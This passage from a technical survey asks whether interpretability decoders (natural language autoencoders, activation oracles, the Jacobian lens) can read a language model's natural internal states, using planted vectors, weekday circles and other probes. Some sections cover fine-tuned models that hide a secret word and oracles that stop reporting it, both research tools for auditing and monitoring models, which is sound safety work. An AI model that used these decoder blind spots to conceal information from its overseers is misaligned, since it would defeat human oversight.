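Decoders often cope with artificial vectors other than planted ones, though they should do badly on these too if planted vectors were as foreign to them as the argument suggests. Karvonen and colleagues took models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, and subtracted the original model's activations from theirs. The oracles had never trained on differences between activations, yet an auditing agent that used them scored about 2 out of 5, which corresponds to identifying the subject of the bad advice. A method designed for such differences and tuned for each task got the same score.

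Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same with NLAs. When they added and subtracted activations to form analogies, the NLA's descriptions mostly gave the analogy's answer and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. For most secret-word models, the NLA could also identify the word from the difference between the model's activations and those of its original. Reinforcement learning on such differences raised the success rate on models the NLA had not seen. Decoders are therefore somewhat less accurate on kinds of vectors absent from their training, but they can still read many of them.

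Bazzani and Mossing's results bear more directly on the question, because they tested the same NLAs on planted vectors and on natural text. Late in training, they added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, using another language model to check the claims against the text. The NLAs then made more accurate claims about natural text but named planted concepts less often. A likely reason is that a planted concept is unrelated to the document, so naming it looks like the false claims that the penalty discourages.

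The two kinds of score also diverged during ordinary training. The NLAs kept getting better at naming planted concepts for most of the run. Their scores on identifying the era of a prose passage, and the methods Qwen used to solve mathematics problems without writing out its working, rose early and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Qwen's weights didn't change in either case, so its encoding cannot have caused these shifts. A developer who used planted vectors to decide when to stop training could therefore end up with an NLA that is worse at reading some natural states. Neither experiment matched the planted and natural states for strength, so they don't show which kind is harder to read.

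### True themes with false details

NLA descriptions often get the subject right but the details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a text about a historical dynasty, for which an NLA may name a king the text never mentions. They found that claims about the theme are true more often than specific ones, and that claims which recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Training might have been expected to favour true claims, because deleting one from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

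When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. These percentages are not exactly error rates for reading activations, because a claim about what the model predicts will come next can be correct even if the text so far doesn't support it.

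One reason why training tolerates false or incomplete descriptions lies in the reward. Suppose that all activations have length 1. For an activation H and a reconstruction u, also of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2H·u. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the expected loss is 2 − 2μ·u, and the best choice of u brings it down to

2 − 2‖μ‖

The reward for a perfect reconstructor therefore depends only on the average. Suppose the four seasons on their circle are equally likely. Without a description, μ is zero and the loss is 2. The description "spring or autumn" rules out half the possibilities, but the two are opposite each other on the circle, so μ is still zero and the loss is still 2. Training doesn't reward this partial knowledge, although it would reward the description "spring".

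Lek and colleagues replaced this reward with one that gives credit for such knowledge. Their reconstructor uses the description to remove noise from a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies between spring and summer, "spring or autumn" is enough to identify spring. With this reward, 61% to 73% of the claims lacked support, compared with 78% to 84% for the standard method on the same three models, and the descriptions were about equally useful for answering questions. The target models and layers were the same, so the difference came from how the NLA was trained. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone. Most claims also remained unsupported, so there may be other causes.

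Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether false details in a description make one NLA's reconstructions less accurate. The study compared pairs of descriptions to see which led to a vector closer to the real activation. The NLA's own description did so in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with a copy of itself in which one claim had been made false. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is barely distinguishable from chance. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw the philosophical conclusion that a sentence can pick out an activation while describing it wrongly.

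However, the test behind Denamganaï's figure treats the NLA's own description as true. Many claims in such descriptions are false, so some comparisons may have set one false claim against another. In those comparisons, even a reconstructor that is sensitive to the truth would be expected to score 50%.

### Which faults could come from the encoding

If a score changes while the activation stays the same, the cause must be the decoder or the question. Sensitivity to wording is the clearest case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into question-answering oracles and found that simple rewordings moved scores by about 10 points in either direction. For example, they asked either why the assistant had given an answer or whether ethical concern was the reason. They suspect that their narrow training data made this sensitivity worse.

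Poor calibration also has little to do with encoding. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles frequently answer even when their confidence is low, because nobody trained them to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* asked the four oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and the ratings were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. But when the experimenters sampled 20 answers to the same question, the share that agreed was a good guide to whether the answer was right. The oracle's probabilities therefore reflected uncertainty that its written ratings left out. Similarly, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles which stop naming a concept still carry it in linearly readable form.

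It is harder to tell whether vague answers come from the decoder's training or from the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites work by Jakkli and colleagues in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. Training alone can cause vagueness. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training instead of only at the end, the descriptions became vague and hedged, though the activations were of the same kind. But a decoder that can detect only the strongest features of an activation should also give a vague answer, which would accurately reflect how little it can read.

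Of the decoder's faults, getting themes right but details wrong looks most like an effect of encoding. A theme such as Korean history probably activates many related features at many tokens, while the name of one king may be a faint feature at a few tokens. The interference calculation predicts that a decoder will read the theme easily and miss the name, but not that it will then invent a king. Training better explains the invention, because the supervised stage teaches the verbalizer to write specific descriptions whether or not it can read the specifics. Separating the two causes would require testing whether another decoder can recover the correct details from the same activations where an NLA gets them wrong.

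## The case that the limit is what can be put into words

A third view is that a decoder can report a state only if the state has a form that leads to words or the decoder has learned to put it into words. The first two arguments focused instead on how clearly a state stands out and how good the decoder is at picking it out. In this third view, geometry matters only through its effect on those two conditions, so a decoder could fail to report a strong state with its own direction and still report a faint one.

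Information in this form is verbalizable, which *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines as information that a model does not output but could if asked. For example, a model that continues a Spanish story rarely mentions that the story is in Spanish, but it can if asked.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens to find verbalizable information. The idea is to nudge an activation at a middle layer and work out which words the model becomes more likely to produce. For a nudge at token position t, the effect on the final layer at the same or a later position t′ is a table of derivatives, the Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per unit of change in one number of the middle activation. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables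 over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

They then multiply J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U, the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is a direction in activation space that belongs to one token. The row for "spider" is the direction that, on average, most raises the score of "spider", now or later in the text. To read an activation h, they compute

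softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The highest-ranking tokens serve as the description.

The lens averages effects across contexts, so it can miss a direction whose effects are large but cancel out. For example, if a push along direction p raises the score of "Spanish" by 1 in each of four contexts, and the same push along q changes it by 2, −2, 1 and −1, the averages are 1 and 0. The lens picks up p and misses q, although q has the larger effect in two of the four contexts. Gurnee and colleagues average on purpose, because they are looking for states that the model is generally disposed to put into words, not states that happen to affect a word in one context.

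The lens often finds words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" shows up at intermediate layers. Swapping the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the lens vectors overlap, and many combinations of them add up to the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sparse combinations, usually of at most 25 lens vectors and never with negative weights. The J-space is the set of activations that such combinations can produce exactly. Any other vector splits into its J-space part, which is the closest point in the J-space, and a remainder. Finding the J-space part is close to the sparse recovery described earlier, with the lens vectors as the dictionary. In the layers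 they measured, the J-space part explained at most 10% of the variance of natural activations beyond what random directions would explain.

### Splitting a planted vector in two

Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, using vectors made by Lindsey's recipe, which testers also use for planting. The J-space part, built from 16 lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of a concept vector's variance. To test which part the model's reports depend on, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. While it did so, they replaced the item it had picked with another, using either the J-space parts of the two concept vectors or the remainders, scaled to the same length. A replacement succeeded if the new item was among the model's top five outputs.

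The remainder might still work indirectly, if later layers detect the concept in it and write that concept into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the test while clamping the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run.

They also tested states that the model forms by itself, using 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, such as the country in a question about a country's capital. They found a direction for each middle step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply that step in different ways. Here an exchange succeeded if the answer that fits the new middle step became the model's first choice.

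| What the experimenters exchanged | Naming an item | Questions with a middle step |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the clamp | 0% | 6% |

Part of the contrast in the naming task comes from the method. The lens vector for "rugby" is by definition the direction that makes "rugby" more likely on average, and fitting the J-space part leaves a remainder roughly at right angles to the lens vectors used. If "rugby" is among them, the remainder has almost no average effect on that word. The experiment also shows that an average computed from tiny nudges in unrelated text predicts the effect of a large change in one particular conversation. The clamp has a similar weakness. In the last layers, a lens vector nearly coincides with the direction the model uses to compute a word's output score, so a clamp that reaches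 those layers directly blocks the model from outputting the word. The questions with a middle step are better evidence, because the exchanged concept (China, say) is not the word the model outputs (Beijing).

### What the split implies for planted vectors

Most of an ordinary planted vector, then, contributes little to the model's reports. If the share of variance is a share of squared length, the J-space part is about a quarter (√0.065) as long as the whole vector. A vector planted at strength 4 then has a J-space part of strength about 1 and a remainder of strength about 3.9. Raising the strength therefore adds far more to the remainder than to the part that leads to words. This may be one reason why Lindsey's models named so few planted concepts and became incoherent under very strong injections.

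*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, calls representations outside the J-space "less reportable", so "unreportable" would be too strong for the remainder. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, also points out that share of variance does not directly measure amount of information. Both parts of a "bread" vector come from prompts about bread, so a model that can report the small part loses little information by ignoring the large one.

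Natural states look much like planted vectors on this measure. The J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance of the middle-step directions and at most 10% of the variance of whole activations. These figures were computed with different numbers of lens vectors, so they are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that planted vectors are more verbalizable than natural states in general.

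The choice of planted concepts may still bias the test. Lindsey's recipe records the activation just before the model starts talking about the concept, when the model probably represents it in a form that leads to words. Researchers usually also check that a planted vector makes the model talk about its concept, which would add to the bias. If what matters is whether a state can be put into words, both steps select for the property that makes a state easy to report. The test leaves out states that the model uses but never talks about.

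### Doubts about the lens

The 6 to 7% figure depends on the lens used to measure it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent features", roughly directions along which a small change grows strongly and consistently. A state whose effect varies with the context, like q in the example above, will tend to end up in the remainder even if the model can talk about it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the bias in the lens's linear approximation and reports that a modified lens is much better at reading intermediate concepts. So a better lens might assign more of a concept vector to the reportable part. The Jacobian lens also has vectors only for single tokens, which leaves out many concepts that take several tokens to express.

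Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. But in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda regards the lens as an approximation that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. Nanda and two collaborators repeated several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of experimenter error or because the model is weaker than Claude. On questions with a middle step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda attributes this to the questions being too easy. These results are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is, and the evidence for the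 contrast between 59% and 5% still comes from Claude models.

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel attacks the J-space as a way to track consciousness. According to a summary in *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, he objects that the definition of a workspace retains little beyond what naturally goes along with reportability. That is a serious objection to claims about consciousness, but it matters less here because the question is about reportability itself. Hoel also notes that the logit lens, an older method that applies W_U directly to a middle-layer activation, already captures much of the same structure. If so, the finding does not depend on the Jacobian.

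### Information that a model uses but does not report

The third view depends on there being natural states that a model demonstrably has, but in a form that does not lead to words. Gurnee and colleagues found such a state for the width of a line of text. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines at about the right column, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how wide the lines of one passage were, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. Replacing every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The results were similar across eleven passages.

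A word can also appear in the lens without the model using it for the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" made the model call the language French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

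The line-width case suggests a difference between self-report and separate decoders. Asking the target model a question can bring a state into the J-space, because the model reads the question before it processes the passage or answers. Asking an activation oracle can't do this, because the target's activation has already been saved, with the state in whatever form it had while the target was doing something else.

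In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) describe an unreported state that a linear probe can easily read. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes on the activations at the full stops. The activations during each character's description held both that character's trait and the previous character's. The model stored the two traits in almost unrelated directions, or "slots". It used the slot for the previous character to work out who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. To answer a direct question, such as whether anyone in the story was tall, it used only the slot for the current character, although the other slot also contained the answer.

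Both traits are linearly encoded at the same token, so neither a curved representation nor the lack of a readable direction can explain why the model answers from only one of them. The model may leave the other slot unused because it can attend to the earlier tokens that first described the character. The experiment also tests the model's own answers rather than a decoder's. A decoder that receives only the later token cannot attend to the earlier ones, and the result does not rule out that it could learn to use both slots.

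### Learning to report, and learning not to

A model may have to learn to report information even when its activations clearly contain it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tracked this ability over the training of the open model OLMo 3 32B. The experimenters gave the model nine numbered sentences, added a vector at the first layer to every token of one of them, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation at that layer. They also used a linear probe to answer the same question from the activation at the position where the model was about to answer.

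Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right in 98.3% of trials and the model in 11.1%, which is chance. In the released base model, the probe was right in 99.1% and the model in 89.6%. The probe could therefore read the information almost perfectly at both stages, while the model's ability to report it improved. The released model's accuracy was only 37.7% when the experimenters added the vector at layer 6 instead.

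The comparison favors the probe, which was trained on 288 labelled trials, while the model saw no examples. A model so early in training may also be unable to answer questions of this kind about anything. The task was only to locate a disturbance, not to interpret it, and half of the vectors were random and had no meaning. The study therefore shows that a probe can read information that the model does not report, but not how often this happens with meaningful states.

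Training can also make a decoder worse at reporting a particular state. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* started from versions of Qwen3-8B that each had a secret word, one of "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". In the cooperative versions, the model gave hints about its word without saying it. The experimenters then trained separate oracles on activations from the original model and from each secret-word model. One might expect an oracle trained on a particular model to become a specialist in reading it. The opposite happened with the cooperative models whose fine-tuning consisted only of secret-word data:

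| Oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| The model under test | 35% | 51% |

The failure was specific to the word. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model did badly on "leaf" but could still recover other words, and the pattern persisted when one model hid two words. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations picked out the right word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, so the oracle had information about the word that it failed to report. More of this information was lost in the later layers. Removing the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 alone partly restored the word.

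The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training activation and so never helped to tell one answer from another. The oracle is unlikely to have inherited the secrecy, because every oracle in the study is an adapter on the ordinary Qwen3-8B. The study acknowledges that its probes on the secret-word models can succeed by recognising which fine-tuned model an activation came from rather than the word. The original oracle's 94% is therefore stronger evidence than the probe results that the word could be read from the activations. The experiment covers one base model and five words. With models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

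Decoders trained by reconstruction show a related gap. Denamganaï recounts a result by Chalnev, whose decoder wrote descriptions that identified the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than the decoder did, so some of the information the probes used did not reach the text in usable form.

Bazzani and Mossing distinguish three reasons why an NLA might leave something out: the activation lacks the information, training doesn't reward reporting it, or the NLA hasn't yet learned to report it. They suspect the information is missing for bloggers' ages, where neither longer training nor better inputs helped and even Claude Opus 4.8 had trouble inferring them from the text. The falling scores on the era of a prose passage may reflect a lack of reward, and the long-lasting gains on secret words and planted concepts fit an NLA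 that is still learning. Any of these causes can produce a low score on a natural state, but only missing information is a fact about the target model.

### Can a separate decoder read the other 93%?

The lens experiments measure what a model can report about itself. A decoder might do better, because it can be trained to put into words what the target model cannot. Bazzani and Mossing chose attributes that an assistant has probably had little training in stating, so the tests in which Qwen did better with an NLA's descriptions than with the text itself suggest that this happens.

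On the other hand, a decoder that starts as a copy of the target inherits its stronger response to some directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the part of a layer that processes each token separately amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. An oracle probably starts with the same bias towards the J-space.

NLAs could reach high reconstruction scores without overcoming this bias. If descriptions conveyed only the J-space part of each activation, and the reconstructor could infer nothing else, the FVE could hardly exceed 0.1, far below what trained NLAs reach. But the reconstructor can infer a great deal about the remainder of the activation. If the same remainder always accompanies "spider" in the J-space, the verbalizer can read only the J-space part and write "spider", and the reconstructor can supply the rest from what it learned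 in training. A high FVE therefore shows that the text carries information about the remainder, but not that the verbalizer read it there.

Giving the decoder only the remainder would settle this. In a comment on the research, Pranav Viswanath reports an experiment of this kind on Llama-70B, using one of Anthropic's NLAs. Viswanath split concept vectors in two and repeated Lindsey's injection test with each part. When the model received the part outside the J-space, it denied that anyone had injected a thought. That part still had causal effects, and Viswanath read it with the NLA. This is the most direct evidence that a decoder can read what the model doesn't report, but it is one informal result on one model.

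Line width would be a good natural state to test, because the correct answer is known and the model uses it whether or not anyone asks. A tester could give a decoder activations from two runs on the same passage, one in which the model only continues the text and one in which it has to state the width. If the decoder named the width in both, decoders would not share the limits of self-report. If it succeeded only when the model had to state the width, and a linear probe could read the width equally well in both runs, the likely reason would be the form of the state.

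## Are circular and other curved representations hard to decode?

A planted vector is a single direction, but language models store some concepts along curves. In the best-known example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. Tests with planted vectors would not reveal whether decoders read single directions well but circles badly.

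### Circles for days and months

Any two features give a point in a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that distinguishes a true two-dimensional feature from a pair of ordinary ones. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent, meaning p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and breeds of dog are an example of the second case. A feature that can't be split this way is irreducible.

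Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close the data come to meeting them. One score is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and the other is the largest share of points that lie close to one straight line. Seven points on a circle look irreducible on both scores, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to at most two values under any rotation, and no line passes through more than two of the points.

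Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, which use as few directions as possible for each activation and so tend to cover a circle with many similar directions instead of two axes. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the results. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other interpretable examples, either because such features are rare or because the method misses them.

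Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. In both models, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a circle, moved the point to another day's position, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get right.

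*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition. Some neurons respond to both weekday questions and sums of numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7. So the circle may represent the starting day without being where the model does the calculation. A decoder that only has to name the day needs only that representation.

### Seven spokes instead of a ring

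A continuous circle would be harder to decode than seven points, because the decoder would have to put every position between Monday and Tuesday into words. Engels and colleagues saw signs of continuity in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, whether the positions between days mean anything.

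Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for each day of the week, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved an activation along it in equal steps at layer 2. Activations in later layers barely changed near a day but changed rapidly between days. Sensitivity, the change at layer 28 per unit of change at layer 2, had a minimum at each of the seven days, and these minima extended outwards from the circle like spokes. Earlier research had found low sensitivity in regions where activations normally occur, so the pattern suggests seven separate states. Part of the pattern comes from the output scores for the names of the days, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those scores. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported smooth changes in behaviour along a similar curve. Gupta and colleagues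 found smooth changes only when they moved the activation at a late layer.

The time of day does not fill the gaps between neighbouring days on the circle. Across 22 clock times, the time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The model stores clock time almost entirely outside the plane of the circle. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours.

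When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to one of the two days rather than falling between them. It moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. At even odds, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty.

To study natural text, Gupta and colleagues analysed about 33,000 web excerpts that end in the name of a day. The activations for one day typically lay 0.65 circle radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and left seven clean clusters, so most of the original scatter came from context that shifts all seven days together.

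Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not carry over to something like colour, because weekdays are discrete. But for weekdays, a decoder seems to need only the names of the seven days and perhaps a level of confidence.

### Reading a day from the circle

In this example, the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and each day 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees, after the last. An activation at angle θ has coordinates x₁ = cos θ and x₂ = sin θ. The table gives the readings from two projections, one along the horizontal axis and one along an axis tilted by 12.9 degrees.

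| Day | Angle | Horizontal axis | Tilted axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | −0.78 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The horizontal axis gives Thursday and Friday the same value, as it does Wednesday and Saturday, and Tuesday and Sunday. The tilted axis gives each day a different value, but Monday and Tuesday are only 0.19 apart on it, compared with 0.87 on the circle, so a little noise would make it hard to tell them apart.

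Seven projections do much better. Number the days from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, and give each day the score

cos(θ − 2πk/7) = x₁ cos(2πk/7) + x₂ sin(2πk/7)

The cosine and sine on the right are fixed numbers for each day, so every score is a linear readout. For an activation at Thursday, the Thursday score is 1, the scores for Wednesday and Friday are 0.62, and the rest are lower. The correct day always has the highest score, even when an uncertain sentence moves the point towards the centre, because all seven scores shrink in proportion. An ordinary linear classifier with seven classes works this way, so a curved layout can still be linearly readable.

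The shift caused by context is a bigger obstacle than the curve. If the scatter in natural text is normally distributed with equal spread in every direction, a reader that used only the plane of the circle and picked the highest-scoring day would be wrong about a third of the time. With the shared shift removed, it would be wrong less than 1% of the time. A decoder can't subtract the average of seven versions because it receives only one, but it also receives the rest of the activation, which carries information about the context and might let it estimate the shift. This shift is another case of interference, which also affects features on straight lines.

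### Planting a day on another day

Curvature can cause more trouble for the tester than for the decoder. Suppose a tester wants to move a text about Thursday one day forward and plants the difference "Tuesday minus Monday":

Tuesday − Monday = (0.62, 0.78) − (1, 0) = (−0.38, 0.78)

Thursday + difference = (−0.90, 0.43) + (−0.38, 0.78) = (−1.28, 1.22)

The result has a radius of 1.76 and an angle of 136 degrees, which puts it between Wednesday and Thursday, whereas Friday is at 206 degrees. A one-day step points in a different direction from each day on the circle, and the step from Thursday to Friday points almost opposite to the step from Monday to Tuesday. A decoder that answered "Thursday" would be reading the activation correctly, but the tester would mark it wrong.

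Subtracting the mean of the other concepts, as the standard recipe does, avoids this problem in an unrelated text. The vectors for the seven days add up to zero, so Tuesday minus the mean of the other six is 7/6 of Tuesday, in the same direction. But if the text already mentions Thursday, adding this vector gives an angle of 97 degrees, which is closest to Wednesday. Tuesday gets the highest score only once the planted vector is about 2.25 times as long as the Thursday vector. The two days merge into a third because they lie on the same circle, whereas two features with separate directions would both remain visible in the sum. In Gupta and colleagues' sentences about two days, the activation stayed near one of the days, which suggests that the model avoids such merging when it forms the state itself.

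A tester can avoid the error by replacing the old day instead of adding to it. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations along the curve, they subtracted the average activation for the day in the text and added the point they wanted. This requires knowing which value the text already encodes.

No such correction was necessary for the analogies on which Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested NLAs, such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy". Given the vector for the second word plus the third minus the first, the NLAs named the fourth word in 80 to 87% of cases, and in 77 to 82% even when the third word alone never led them to the answer. The questions cover relations such as capitals, currencies and verb tenses, where the step from one word to the other should point in roughly the same direction for every pair, but they leave out the calendar. For "Monday is to Tuesday as Thursday is to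 …", the combined vector should read as Thursday if the days lie on a circle. An NLA that answered "Friday" would have to be using something outside the plane of that circle.

### Codes that no linear readout recovers

The product of two signs is a truly nonlinear code. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and let the state of interest be ab, which is +1 when the signs match. No linear readout can recover ab, for the same reason that none could tell whether two colours differed. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) encoded two such signs in 64-dimensional vectors. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, which is chance level, while a quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of coordinates, was always right.

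Whether a circle can be read linearly also depends on the question. A straight line can cut off only an unbroken arc, so one linear readout can tell the weekend from the rest of the week but cannot pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday together. Lee and Kondor tested the general case with labels that alternate N times around a circle. For every N from 2 to 8, a polynomial probe of degree N − 1 did no better than chance, and one of degree N scored at least 98.5%. The lower-degree probe fails because it can change sign at most 2N − 2 times around the circle, while the labels change 2N times. For N = 2, the label is the product of two signs.

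Codes of this kind are harder to find in language models. Lee and Kondor tested agreement between subject and verb in three small Pythia models. They took linear-probe scores from both tokens, combined them in different ways, and compared the results by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the scores gave 0.73 to 0.76, while a rule that multiplied them gave 0.90 to 0.96. But agreement is by definition a match between two properties (whether each word is singular or plural), so computing it from the separate properties requires multiplication. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models store agreement as a product.

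Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a clearer case in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. They trained small networks to repeat a list of tokens and found that the networks used different magnitudes for different positions in the list. Two signs stored in one number show why this defeats a linear readout:

h = a + 0.1b

h can be 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 or −1.1. The second sign, b, is positive at 1.1 and −0.9 and negative at 0.9 and −1.1, so no threshold on h recovers it. A reader first has to work out a from the sign of h, subtract it, and then take the sign of the remainder.

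A decoder has enough layers to do this, but its input may no longer contain the answer. Activation oracles rescale every activation, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues describe the same step for the NLAs they used. If h were the whole activation, rescaling would turn 1.1 and 0.9 into the same vector, and b would be lost. If the activation also held other content, rescaling would preserve the size of h relative to that content, so b could still be readable. This loss may rarely matter, because transformers also rescale the activation before each layer reads it and so make little use of its overall length.

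The weekday circle has a mild magnitude code, since distance from the centre shrinks as uncertainty grows. A tester who plants "Monday" at several times its natural strength may therefore also plant an unnatural degree of certainty.

### Years, beliefs and counts

Weekdays have seven values, but a year or a count has many, and the tester may not know what curve they lie on. Modell's manifold probe finds the curve from examples. Given activations x with known values z, such as release years, it looks for a function f of the year that a linear readout can predict as well as possible:

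minimise E[(f(z) − w·x − b)²]

The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. A penalty keeps f smooth. The probe then finds the direction u in which the activations change as f changes, and repeats the search for further functions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The curve is the sum

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

On the weekday circle, the probe would find the cosine and sine of the angle, or a rotated version of them. An ordinary linear probe starts with one fixed function, such as the year itself, so it can miss other readable functions.

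Modell applied the probe to about 29,500 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. In Llama 2-7b, the most readable function was almost exactly the year, and others roughly separated the decades. Adding 100φ(z) to the activation made the model more likely to give a release date near the chosen year. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and fell sharply after layer 15. Testers can use this method to get a vector to plant for each year. But it assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the activation, which is doubtful for songs, so a vector for 1965 may also encode features of that year's music.

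Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a state that the model has to infer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. As the mean of the numbers went from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curved path. A linear classifier trained to pick the mean from nine values, 50 apart, was right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. A probe trained only to tell 300 from 350 got steadily worse on pairs further along the path. A set of linear probes, each reliable on its own stretch, can therefore read a curve even when no single direction works along all of it.

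Planting a difference went wrong in a real model, much as it does on the weekday circle. Sarfati and colleagues subtracted the average activation for a mean of 300 from the average for a mean of 700, then added half the difference to activations for 300. The model's predictions centred on 500 but spread much more widely than the intended standard deviation of 100. Moving the activations along the curved path instead kept the spread much closer to 100. A decoder that described the altered state as "around 500, but very unsure" would be right, even if the tester had labelled it only as 500.

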